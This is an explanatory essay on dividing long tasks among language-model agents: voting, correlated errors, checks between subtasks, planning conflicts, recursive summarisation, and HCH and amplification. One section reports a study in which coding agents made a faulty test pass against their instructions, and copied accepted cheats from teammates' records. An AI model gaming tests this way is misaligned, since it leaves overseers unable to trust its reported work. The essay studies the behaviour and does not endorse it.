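Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the strategy for solving the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk alone. This reduced the puzzle to a million small clerical steps. If the strategy had been wrong, the agents could have voted correctly on every step and still failed. The run shows that agents can carry out a very long plan, but it doesn't test whether they can find one. The researchers acknowledge that a short computer program could do the same.

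Each agent also received the complete state of the puzzle, which is a list of where the 20 disks are. Earlier moves could affect later ones only through those positions. The ledger has no such compact state because of its refunds.

The program that counted the votes could check directly whether two answers were the same. It could also compare the reference numbers of matched payments. If each match is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 98.8 per cent chance of getting all 12,000 right. But two agents that explain an unmatched payment will word their explanations differently, so someone has to decide whether they agree. If a language model does that, its mistakes will affect the vote.

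The researchers have also let agents vote on how to divide a problem and how to combine the parts. This gave perfect results on multiplications of two five-digit numbers, given enough votes, and reached their target of 95 per cent on six-digit numbers. These problems still have exact answers, so the experiment doesn't show that voting would work on a report or an investigation.

Isolating each step may itself be valuable. *LEAD* (2026) compared agents that each did one small step with an agent that merely had a shortened context, and found that isolation improved reliability more than the shorter context did.

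### When the voters share a mistake

The calculation for MAKER assumes that the votes are independent. Votes from copies of one model often aren't, since the copies have the same training, prompt and input. A shared failure is an error that several workers make because of what they have in common.

A simple model that Anchan and Sen use shows how much this matters. Let ε be the chance that a single answer is wrong. With probability ρ, a common cause determines all the answers, so they are all right or all wrong together. Otherwise they are independent, and the vote goes wrong with some smaller probability *v*. The error rate after voting is then

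ρε + (1 − ρ)*v*

More votes can bring *v* close to zero, but the error rate never falls below ρε. If ε is 1 per cent and ρ is 5 per cent, at least one payment in 2,000 stays wrong on average, however many agents vote. In a ledger of 12,000 payments, that is six errors. The chance of a flawless ledger is at most 0.25 per cent, instead of the 98.8 per cent that independent votes would give. A 90 per cent chance of completing a million steps would require a ρ of about one in 100,000 or less.

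MAKER's errors seem to have been unusually independent. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong in both runs. But in the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting. The model kept reading a list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top of a peg when it was at the bottom, and put disk 13 on it. Some agents added disk 13 to the beginning of the list and others to the end, so the votes for the same wrong move were split between different answers. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one on even a single step, voting makes failure almost certain, however high the average accuracy is.

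Rewording the prompt for each voter, or using different models, may make such errors less likely to coincide. Another option is to use the computation for longer thinking by one agent. In Anchan and Sen's model, adding votes eventually beats longer thinking only if ρε is lower than the error rate that would remain after unlimited thinking. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3 12B the same number of tokens either to answer repeatedly and vote or to reason step by step. Voting helped only slightly, and reasoning helped much more. This was probably not a test of independent votes, because all the voters saw the same history, including any errors in it.

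### Cheating that spreads

Workers can also lose their independence by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent that made the faulty test pass was therefore cheating.

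In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in several of these experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
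| A network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| The same kind of network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

If five agents vote on a solution and each has an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, a majority cheats 0.3 per cent of the time. If they have all seen an accepted cheat and each has a 94 per cent chance of cheating, a majority cheats 99.8 per cent of the time. Voting therefore makes a cheating result less likely in the first case but almost certain in the second.

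Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. The AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the rejected code cheated too. There may be two reasons why workers copy a cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, which suggests that an accepted label acts as permission. Whatever its label, the code also demonstrates a way to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

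The habit could also carry over to another problem, which makes it resemble self-conditioning. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose record had also been empty the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. GPT-5.6 Luna thinks before it answers but still carried over a bad method, even if thinking might have stopped the arithmetic slips in Sinha and colleagues' test.

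The effect depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them, and no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task contained a test that honest solutions failed. Such tests are presumably rare in ordinary work.

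However, the shared records that help the September agent find a March payment could also show it that another agent closed an unexplained gap with an invented "adjustment" and passed the check. Agents can share payment records without sharing how they handled the difficult ones. Voters should not see each other's answers before they vote. Keeping rejected work out of the record also seems sensible, although Vaid has not tested whether that stops such practices from spreading.

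### Checks between subtasks

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in existing systems. Six experts examined records of 150 runs and identified 14 kinds of failure. When they labelled runs separately, their agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a language model to label 1,642 runs.

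| Type of failure | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | repeating finished steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not knowing when to stop | 44% |
| Between agents | not asking for missing information, ignoring what another agent said | 32% |
| Verification | stopping too early, checking too little or incorrectly | 24% |

These shares measure how often a failure appears, not how many runs would succeed without it. A repeated step is also easier to spot in the record of a run than an omitted fact, so the share of failures between agents may be too low. Many systems had a verifier, but it often made only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled. Adding a check against the overall goal improved one system's success by 15.6 per cent.

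A check's usefulness depends on both the errors it catches and the false alarms it raises. Suppose the agents get 120 of the 12,000 payments wrong. A reviewer that catches 90 per cent of errors finds 108 and misses 12. If it also objects to 5 per cent of the correct matches, it raises 594 false alarms, so most of its objections are mistaken. If the agents then wrongly change 2 per cent of those 594 matches, they add about 12 new errors, as many as the reviewer missed. The company also pays for the reviewer to read every payment and for the agents to reconsider 702 of them.

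A program can often check a subtask with less compute and fewer false alarms. It can confirm that no bank line has two matches, that the amounts agree and that each month opens with the previous month's closing balance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that, when agents save skills for later use, a skill with a testable condition is a stronger guarantee than an unverified lesson. But tests catch only the errors someone thought to check for, and the bank checks above would miss a refund paired with the wrong payment of the same amount.

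For everything else, a company can ask the worker to review its own answer or give the answer to a fresh checker. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that self-review without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. The survey describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 started with 66 per cent of answers right and corrected 26.8 per cent of its errors, while the strongest model started with 94 per cent right and corrected only 16.7 per cent. One proposed explanation is that the few errors a strong model makes are hard to notice. The strongest model was still a much better choice. If neither model spoilt any correct answers, about 5 per cent of the strongest model's answers would still be wrong after review, compared with 25 per cent of GPT-3.5's.

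Vaid's experiment gives some reason to prefer a fresh checker. The reviewer was another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that often cheated, and it still rejected all but one of the cheats. But a broken explicit rule is easy to spot in a short piece of code. Although a fresh copy is not biased towards the earlier reasoning, it may misread the same list of disks in the same way. Anchan and Sen propose multiplying the share of errors a checker catches by one minus its dependence on the worker. With a dependence of 0.5, a reviewer that should catch 90 per cent of errors catches 45 per cent, and 66 wrong payments remain instead of 12. They have not tested this formula, and neither Vaid's experiment nor the survey compares self-review with a fresh checker on the same errors.

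It is better to check often than to review everything at the end. *Locating Hidden Failures* found that current models could not reliably identify the first mistake in a long run. On the longest runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models lost more accuracy at finding the first error than at judging individual steps. Stronger models handled length better, but a checker that sees one month's work has far less to search than one that sees the whole year. If the checker finds a wrong closing balance in January, the company has to redo only that month, whereas by December eleven other agents may have relied on that balance.

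## Combining results when subtasks affect one another

The combined result can fail even when a checker has approved every subtask, because one worker's correct work may undo another's or make it harder. Researchers in AI planning found this problem in the early 1970s. Their programs split a goal into subgoals and worked out the moves for one subgoal at a time, and they failed even on a problem with three toy blocks. Planners call that block problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman.

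### Three blocks

Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each move takes one block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another uncovered block.

Suppose one worker gets the subtask "A on B" and another gets "B on C". If the first worker goes first, it completes its subtask by moving C to the table and A onto B. The second worker then has to take A off B before it can move B onto C. If the second worker goes first, it puts B onto C in a single move. But C is still on A, so the first worker can't free A without taking B off C.

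| Plan | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "A on B" first | C to table, A onto B; A to table, B onto C; A onto B | 5 |
| "B on C" first | B onto C; B to table, C to table, A onto B; A to table, B onto C; A onto B | 7 |
| Both together | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

In the first two plans, each worker keeps redoing what the other has undone. As Dyer points out in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, the first and last steps of the short plan serve "A on B", and the steps between them serve "B on C". The first worker would therefore have to stop after one move and wait for the second before continuing, but its own subtask gives it no reason to stop.

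Completing one subtask can also make another easier. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, argued that planning researchers had paid too little attention to such cases. Separate workers can miss these chances to reduce work, for example if three agents each sort the same bank statement by supplier.

### Subgoals with no safe order

*Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) defines a set of subgoals as serialisable if a planner can achieve them in some order without ever having to violate one it has already achieved. The two block subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", are not serialisable because neither order works.

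Adding a third subgoal, "C on the table", fixes this. The planner puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, without undoing any step. Korf concluded that the conflict came from the choice of subgoals, not from the blocks. When two subtasks keep undoing each other, it is worth looking for a missing subtask that should come before both.

For some problems, nobody knows a useful set of subgoals. Every published solution to Rubik's Cube moves pieces that are already in place in order to position the others. Korf mentions a trivial exception, in which each subgoal is to get one move closer to the solution, but exhaustive search was the only known way to tell whether a move did that.

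Counting finished subgoals doesn't show how much work is left. Korf calculated how far each of the 3,674,160 positions of the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube is from the solution, and the average was 8.76 moves. He tried four ways of scoring progress, such as counting the pieces already in place. None of the scores rose as the solution got nearer, and the positions they rated closest to it were further away than average. A manager who sees that eleven of twelve subtasks are complete could be misled in the same way if the last one requires changes to the others.

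When no order of subgoals works, a planner can use what Korf calls a macro, a fixed sequence of moves that may break earlier subgoals but restores them all by the end and achieves one more. In *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (Korf, 1982), a program solved the full cube with a table of 238 macros of up to 16 moves each. The solutions were longer than necessary. On the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, macro solutions averaged 39 moves, while the shortest solutions averaged 22. A macro should go to a single worker, because anyone who inspects the work halfway through will see finished parts in disorder and may try to repair them.

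Planning programs still have this difficulty. *Expressing and Exploiting Subgoal Structure in Classical Planning Using Sketches* (Drexler, Seipp and Geffner, 2024) describes a family of algorithms that split a goal into easy subproblems and fail when the goal cannot easily be reached by solving such subproblems one after another. The paper addresses this with a language in which people can describe finer splits.

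### The shortest way out of a room

Subtasks can also fit together perfectly well and still add up to a poor result. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, and the resulting rule is its policy. In the hierarchical version, a programmer first divides the job into subtasks. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* distinguishes two meanings of "best" for such a job:

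- A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies that the given hierarchy allows.
- In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask is done in the best way on its own terms, given how its own subtasks are done.

In Dietterich's example, a robot must leave a room by either of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Leaving the first room is one subtask, and reaching the goal is the other. The goal is six moves beyond the lower door and two beyond the upper one. Suppose the robot starts two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one.

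| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The recursively optimal policy takes the lower door, since that is the shortest way out, and then the shortest path to the goal. It does both subtasks perfectly, but the trip takes two more moves than necessary. The hierarchically optimal policy takes the upper door. The hierarchy limits even that policy. If the programmer had defined the first subtask as leaving by the lower door, no allowed policy could take fewer than eight moves.

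The robot will choose correctly if each door is assigned the number of moves that remain after it. The total is then 2 + 6 moves through the lower door and 4 + 2 through the upper door, so the worker in the first room needs only the 6 and the 2, not a map of the second room. To find such numbers, Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, uses the results to correct the guesses, and repeats. It always reaches a hierarchically optimal policy eventually, though it may take as long as solving the undivided problem.

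*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions another solution, which is to give a subtask the relevant facts about the wider situation, such as the robot's destination. But the program then has to learn separately for each destination how to leave the room. Dietterich chose recursive optimality because a subtask solved without regard to its context can be reused anywhere.

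Poorly chosen endpoints can also keep the robot from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the robot can also move back west, and the second subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot ends the subtask by going back to the first room, then repeats the cycle and never reaches the goal. Dietterich calls this definition of the subtask "very natural" and found such mistakes easy to make.

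The company could make a similar mistake with its ledger by telling each agent to leave as few unmatched payments as possible at the end of its month. The March agent would then accept a doubtful match, and the April agent would find a bank line whose payment had already been matched to another. Telling each agent how much work its choices create for the next one would help here too. If an unmatched payment takes the next agent five minutes to resolve and a wrong match takes thirty, the March agent should accept a match only if the chance that it is wrong is below one in six.

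### Where a split document loses its score

Robots and blocks have exact rules, so it is easy to see where a plan goes wrong. When several agents each read part of a long document, a bad final answer could come from the split, from an agent's misreading or from the merging. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate these by imagining that parts of the system were perfect:

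- Task noise is what the split itself costs. It remains even if every worker writes the best possible report on its piece and an ideal manager merges them.
- Aggregator noise is the further loss from using the real manager with those perfect reports.
- Model noise is the further loss from using the real workers' reports, which get worse as their pieces get longer.

Suppose a perfect answer scores 1, and ideal reports with an ideal manager score 0.9. Using the real manager lowers the score to 0.8, and using the real workers' reports as well lowers it to 0.6. Dividing each score by the one before it gives 0.9, 0.8/0.9 and 0.6/0.8, which multiply to 0.6. The losses in nats are the negative natural logs of these ratios, 0.105, 0.118 and 0.288, which add up to 0.511. The workers account for the largest loss, so better workers could help more than a better manager. Nobody can observe the ideal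 reports on a real task, so Xu and colleagues inferred which loss dominated from how the scores changed with the length of the pieces.

They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024, on six tasks with texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's scores at the full length. Each score is the share of correct answers, except for open questions and summaries, where it measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer.

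| Task | Whole text at once | Pieces of 1,000 tokens | Pieces of 64,000 tokens | Best piece size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 (16,000 or 32,000) |
| Find, say, the second-smallest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.57 (16,000) |
| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.63 (16,000) |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.46 (4,000) |
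| Summarise a book | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 (8,000) |
| Name a masked character in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 (64,000) |

Splitting clearly helped with looking up values and finding numbers. GPT-4o mini scored up to 0.55 on the number task when it worked on pieces of the list, while the stronger GPT-4o scored 0.33 with the whole list. The gain on open questions is less convincing, because only one of the seven piece sizes beat reading the whole text, and picking the best of seven biases the comparison toward splitting. Guessing the masked character requires following who talks to whom throughout the script, and Llama lost most of its already low score when the pieces were small. Xu and colleagues attribute this to task noise, but scores were below 0.2 even with the whole script, so the models were also bad at the task.

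The best piece size varied with both the task and the model. Testing each size on five documents found a size with the best possible score in four of six cases, while testing on three documents did so in only one case. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens hardly helped, and Llama's score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54 when 16,000-token pieces overlapped. Overlap restores sentences cut by the split, but it can't connect distant parts of a document, such as the first and last chapters.

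Merging fails if the workers answer the original question instead of the one the manager needs answered. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one worker has 1, 2 and 9 while another has 5, 6 and 7. If each correctly reports the second-smallest number in its piece, the manager receives 2 and 6 and picks 6, but the right answer is 2. Xu and colleagues had another model write the workers' instructions, which were to report the two smallest numbers in each piece. The manager then receives 1, 2, 5 and 6 and can pick 2. Instructions written this way scored visibly better than giving each worker the original question.

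### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI had tried to combine partial results on a much larger scale four years earlier. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at once and the books in its training set averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into pieces. The model summarised each piece, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Each step shortened the text by a factor of about five to ten. The model's input also included as many summaries of earlier parts as would fit, which gave it some context from the story so far.

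To test it, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 and paid two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries of it on a scale of 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 slightly more than 5 per cent of the time and a 5 more than 15 per cent of the time, but on average they were much worse than the human ones.

The summaries often read like a list of events. One early version's summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions a woman called Laura with breast cancer, without explaining who she is or why she matters. The best human summary follows Obama from school in Hawaii to the presidency and includes the strain that politics put on his marriage.

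Some errors came from reading a passage without its context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance. The model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with detective stories, where the summary of an early chapter may leave out a detail that turns out to matter only at the end.

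A theme can disappear even if every summary is good. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through small details. If such a detail is only the tenth most important thing in each chapter, a good chapter summary omits it, although the resentment may be the most important thing in the book. Twelve good monthly reports would likewise omit a supplier's price rises of 1 per cent a month.

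The ratings reflected these losses. People rated the whole-book summaries significantly lower than the summaries at any single step. They judged each step's summary only against the text the model had received for that step, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake could score well. The last merge also discarded information. A question-answering model did better with the summaries from one level below the top than with the final summary, though the lower-level summaries were also longer.

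Training didn't solve the problem. Changes to the lower summaries kept changing the input to the higher ones, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it.

A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, and GPT-6 Astra retrieved items almost perfectly from texts several times as long, so a novel no longer has to be split just to fit. Splitting may still be useful, though. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the three models whose summaries they report by piece size all did best with pieces of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and the two that could also read the whole text at once did worse that way. But the summaries were scored by overlapping words, which hardly measures whether a summary has caught a theme, so these results don't show that splitting now keeps what it lost in 2021.

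### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to reorder the subtasks, if a safe order exists and someone can find it. Twelve subtasks have about 479 million possible orders, too many to try, so a planner needs to know the dependencies in advance. Reordering may also make workers that used to run at the same time wait for each other. Extra resources sometimes avoid the wait. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) observes that a bowl of ingredients can't hold anything else until the cook is finished with it, and that people usually deal with this by owning enough bowls rather than drawing up a schedule. Bun's agents got extra copies of their shared folder for much the same reason, but someone then has to merge the copies.

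Passing a shared constraint down to the workers prevents a conflict. The prices on the doors and the instruction to report two numbers instead of one are both constraints of this kind. Like any design rule, each adds little to a worker's context, but somebody has to foresee the conflict.

If nobody foresaw the conflict, a coordinator can look at the first results and change the subtasks. Sussman's *Progress Report* (1973) describes how this would work in HACKER, a program that wrote and debugged its own plans for stacking blocks. HACKER has to put blocks A and B side by side on C. It puts A in the middle, where it is most stable, which leaves no room for B, so it has to push A into a corner. Afterwards it looks for blocks that it moved twice in a row and changes the first instruction so that A goes straight into the corner. Sussman had not yet programmed this repair, but it would let HACKER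 place both blocks the next time without having to move A again.

Revisions can get out of hand, because changing one subtask may force changes in others. If each revised subtask makes *r* others need revision on average, and *r* is less than 1, a single change leads to

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

revisions in total. With *r* at 0.5 that is two, and with *r* at 0.9 it is ten. If *r* is 1 or more, the revisions may never end, and a single agent should probably take over the subtasks involved. The coordinator also has to read enough of every result to notice the conflict, which brings back some of the long context that the split avoided.

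A second pass helps when the importance of a detail becomes clear only later. Each worker rereads its chapter with a summary of the entire book, so it can recognise a clue because it knows who the murderer is. For a novel of 130,000 tokens in 17 pieces, the second reading adds 130,000 tokens, and giving each worker a 400-token summary adds only 6,800 more. In the ledger example, the company could send all twelve agents a list of unexplained refunds and have them search their months again. They would find the March payment unless the September agent had left the refund off the list after pairing it with a different payment of the same size.

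A second pass also can't recover a theme that the first summary missed completely, because the workers won't know to look for it. To catch the rising prices, the company would do better to have each agent report every price it finds and have an ordinary program compare them across the year. This adds little work, but someone has to suspect that prices matter before the agents start reading.

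## Splitting recursively: what a tree of short-lived reasoners can compute

If a subtask is still too big for one worker, that worker can split it again and hand out the parts to other workers, who can do the same. This creates a tree in which each worker needs only a little time, however long the whole job is. Much of the theory about what such a tree could do comes from AI alignment research on the factored cognition hypothesis.

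### Humans consulting HCH

The recursive acronym HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a person called Hugh who has to answer a question and can consult a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. So when Hugh asks it a subquestion, he gets the answer of another Hugh, who may have consulted a third, and so on.

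In the basic version, called weak HCH, Hugh sends a copy one question and gets one answer. The copy starts afresh and sees only the text of the question. Christiano's short definition sets no time limit, so Ought's 15 minutes is one possible choice. In a later version, strong HCH, Hugh can have a longer exchange with the same copy, which remembers what they have said. Messages can also contain pointers, which refer to things too large to send, such as a book or another copy. Whoever receives a pointer can open part of what it refers to or pass the pointer on, so many copies can use the same ledger without any of them reading all of it.

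Christiano proposed HCH as a precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment". Nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh, so he also described three practical versions. In the first, an algorithm predicts what Hugh would say after consulting that same algorithm. The second replaces the predictor with a prediction market, and the third replaces it with a system trained to give answers that Hugh rates highly. Christiano hoped that these would be as capable as the technology they were built on and would still reflect Hugh's judgment. He guessed that the third could be that capable and the other two probably could not.

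A reader, cousin_it, objected that a circular definition may have several solutions. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its answer, any answer fits the definition. A fixed time budget avoids this. Hugh must divide the time among his subquestions, so the copies at the bottom have none left to pass on and must answer by themselves.

### Training a model on the tree's answers

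Iterated amplification is a plan for getting the benefit of such a tree without running it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a person and an untrained model, and do four things at once:

1. The person answers sample questions by putting subquestions to copies of the model and combining the replies.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines replies.
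3. The second model takes the person's place and, with copies of the first, answers many more questions.
4. The first model learns to give these answers directly.

At first the model's replies are useless, and the person can answer only easy questions. The model learns to answer those, so the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns too. Each round adds a layer to the tree that the model imitates. If the person splits every question into three subquestions, the tree has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 workers in its bottom layer after ten rounds, but answering a question in any round takes only three calls to the model.

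Christiano and colleagues tested this on five kinds of problem with exact answers. A short program took the person's place and supplied the splits.

| Problem | How the program split it | Times the program was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after a shuffle is repeated up to 63 times? | do half the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | look up the definition, then find the values it uses | 6,000 |
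| What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern such as 0??1??? | fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| How far apart are two points in a network? | find the first point on the way, then its distance from the goal | 24,000 |
| Which label belongs to the group containing a point? | find a point nearer the label, then ask for its label | 20,000 |

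To follow one item through 40 shuffles, the program finds where the item is after 20, then where it ends up after another 20. Splitting each question all the way down would take 40 lookups, the same as following the item one shuffle at a time. A model that can already answer questions about 20 shuffles needs to answer only two.

The models learned all five problems without seeing the correct answers to whole questions. They needed at most modestly more training steps than models trained on the correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification required only the thousands of splits in the table. But each problem came with a split that always worked, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can split real problems.

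They also expected the trained model to stop splitting tasks and perhaps learn "heuristics that treat the problem holistically". This makes the method practical, but it removes one reason for splitting, because a supervisor can't inspect the model's shortcuts the way they could inspect the small steps that produced the training answers. The model has still learned to match answers that people reached by steps they approved of, which may be better than rewarding it for results alone.

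### How much a tree can decide

Complexity theory gives an estimate of how far a tree could go beyond its workers. Take a formula with three variables, each of which can be true or false:

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: (*x* or *y*) and (*y* ≠ *z*)

The formula is true if there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, some *z* makes both conditions hold. A game has the same form, because a player wants to know whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move that wins.

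The first worker can evaluate the formula without understanding all of it, by asking one worker about the case where *x* is true and another about the case where *x* is false. It answers yes if either says yes. Each of those two workers tries both values of *y* and answers yes only if both replies are yes. The next four try both values of *z*, and the eight at the bottom each check a formula with no variables left. The table shows what the four workers that try values of *z* report.

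| *x* | *y* | Is there a *z* that works? |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes, false |
| true | false | yes, true |
| false | true | yes, false |
| false | false | no, because neither *x* nor *y* is true |

Both replies are yes when *x* is true, so the first worker answers yes. The tree has 15 workers, and none receives a question longer than the original.

A formula with *n* variables takes *n* layers of splitting. Any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, can be rewritten as such a formula without an exponential increase in length. A tree of polynomial depth can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE, even though each worker does only a quick calculation. It can't decide more, because one computer could follow the tree branch by branch, storing only the unfinished questions on the current branch. Irving, Christiano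 and Amodei (2018) use this in *AI safety via debate* to compare amplification with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and counting the primes among all numbers of a given length.

Deeper trees and pointers extend the range of problems a tree can solve. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger (2020) showed that pointers let amplification decide any problem a computer can decide. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proved that amplification without pointers can still decide every problem solvable in exponential time if the tree can be exponentially deep.

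These results leave out most of the practical difficulties of using a tree. A formula with 50 variables needs 2⁵¹ − 1 workers, or about 2.3 million billion. At 15 minutes each, that is 64 billion years of work. Amplification is supposed to avoid this by training a model, but most computer scientists believe that some PSPACE problems take exponentially long on any computer. If they are right, no model of feasible size could match the tree on all PSPACE problems, and a proof that the perfect tree is safe might not apply to the imperfect model that someone trains. Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

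The proofs also assume that workers make no mistakes. If 25 of the 50 variables are of the "for every" kind, a yes requires at least 2²⁵ workers at the bottom, about 34 million, to answer yes. With one mistake per million answers, the chance that they all get it right is practically zero. Voting could fix this if errors were independent. If each worker is right 99 per cent of the time, and copies vote on each answer until one option leads by five votes, the chance that all 34 million answers are right is better than 99 per cent. But the result could still be wrong if every copy misreads the same formula in the same way.

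Finally, the proofs specify the procedure that the workers follow. For the formula, the next step is obviously to fill in a variable, but Hugh has to find the next step himself when someone asks him whether the company's accounts hide a fraud.

### A tree that imitates a computer

The results for deeper trees suggest a way to avoid searching for good splits, and this method is the main reason to doubt that such results show much about safety. A simple computer can be described as a long tape of cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. A cell's contents after step 20, including whether the head is on it, depend only on that cell and its two neighbours after step 19. A worker asked about cell 7 after step 20 can therefore ask three other workers about cells 6, 7 and 8 after step 19, then look up the answer in a fixed table of rules. The workers at the bottom of the tree read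 the initial tape.

For 20 steps, this tree contains about 5.2 billion questions, but only 441 are different, so a shared record of answers would save nearly all the work. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove that language models that can call themselves can do the same kind of computation. Besides the original input, each context must hold little more than a step number and a cell number. For a computation of just under a trillion steps, these numbers have up to 12 digits each.

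So a tree of short-lived workers can run any program, and every computable task can be split. But the splitting was meant to let people understand and check the work. Suppose the company's tree runs a program that someone else designed to hide payments to a supplier. Every worker looks up its cell correctly, and a reviewer who checks all 5.2 billion answers finds no mistakes and doesn't discover the payments. None of the workers knows what the program is for, so its safety depends entirely on whoever wrote it. If factored cognition only means that small steps can produce any computation, it is true but gives no reason to trust the result.

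One reply is that the tree has to find the program before it can run it. Hugh would need a reason to start looking up cells, and a careful Hugh would first ask his copies where the program came from and what it does. The tree would then run only programs that Hugh and his copies understood. But this could rule out programs that work well for reasons no person can follow, including many trained neural networks. Christiano noted in 2016 that the more guarded Hugh is, the less capable the system becomes, and the more likely it is to reflect his interests. He left open whether a prudent person could have a system that is both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

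Another reply is to require that each worker can understand why its question matters. The workers on the formula come close, since each is asked whether a smaller statement is true and can see how the answer bears on the larger one. A question about cell 7 after step 20 fails the requirement. Most people who hope that thinking can be split into small steps probably mean steps that meet this requirement. But the proofs about PSPACE and exponential time concern only computation, so they give no evidence that hard questions can be split into meaningful steps.

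### Models that call themselves

Developers have since built systems in which a language model decides when to call another copy of itself. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep a long text outside the model's context, as a variable in a Python program. The model starts with only basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up, send pieces to other models and store their answers in further variables. A loop of a few lines can make thousands of these calls.

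At depth 1, the models that receive the pieces only answer. At depth 2, they can also write code and call other models, and depth 3 adds one more layer. The table compares these setups with a model that reads the whole text and with one that can write code but can't call other models. GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its calls.

| Task | Model | Whole text | Code only | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
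|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Answer questions about a code repository | GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
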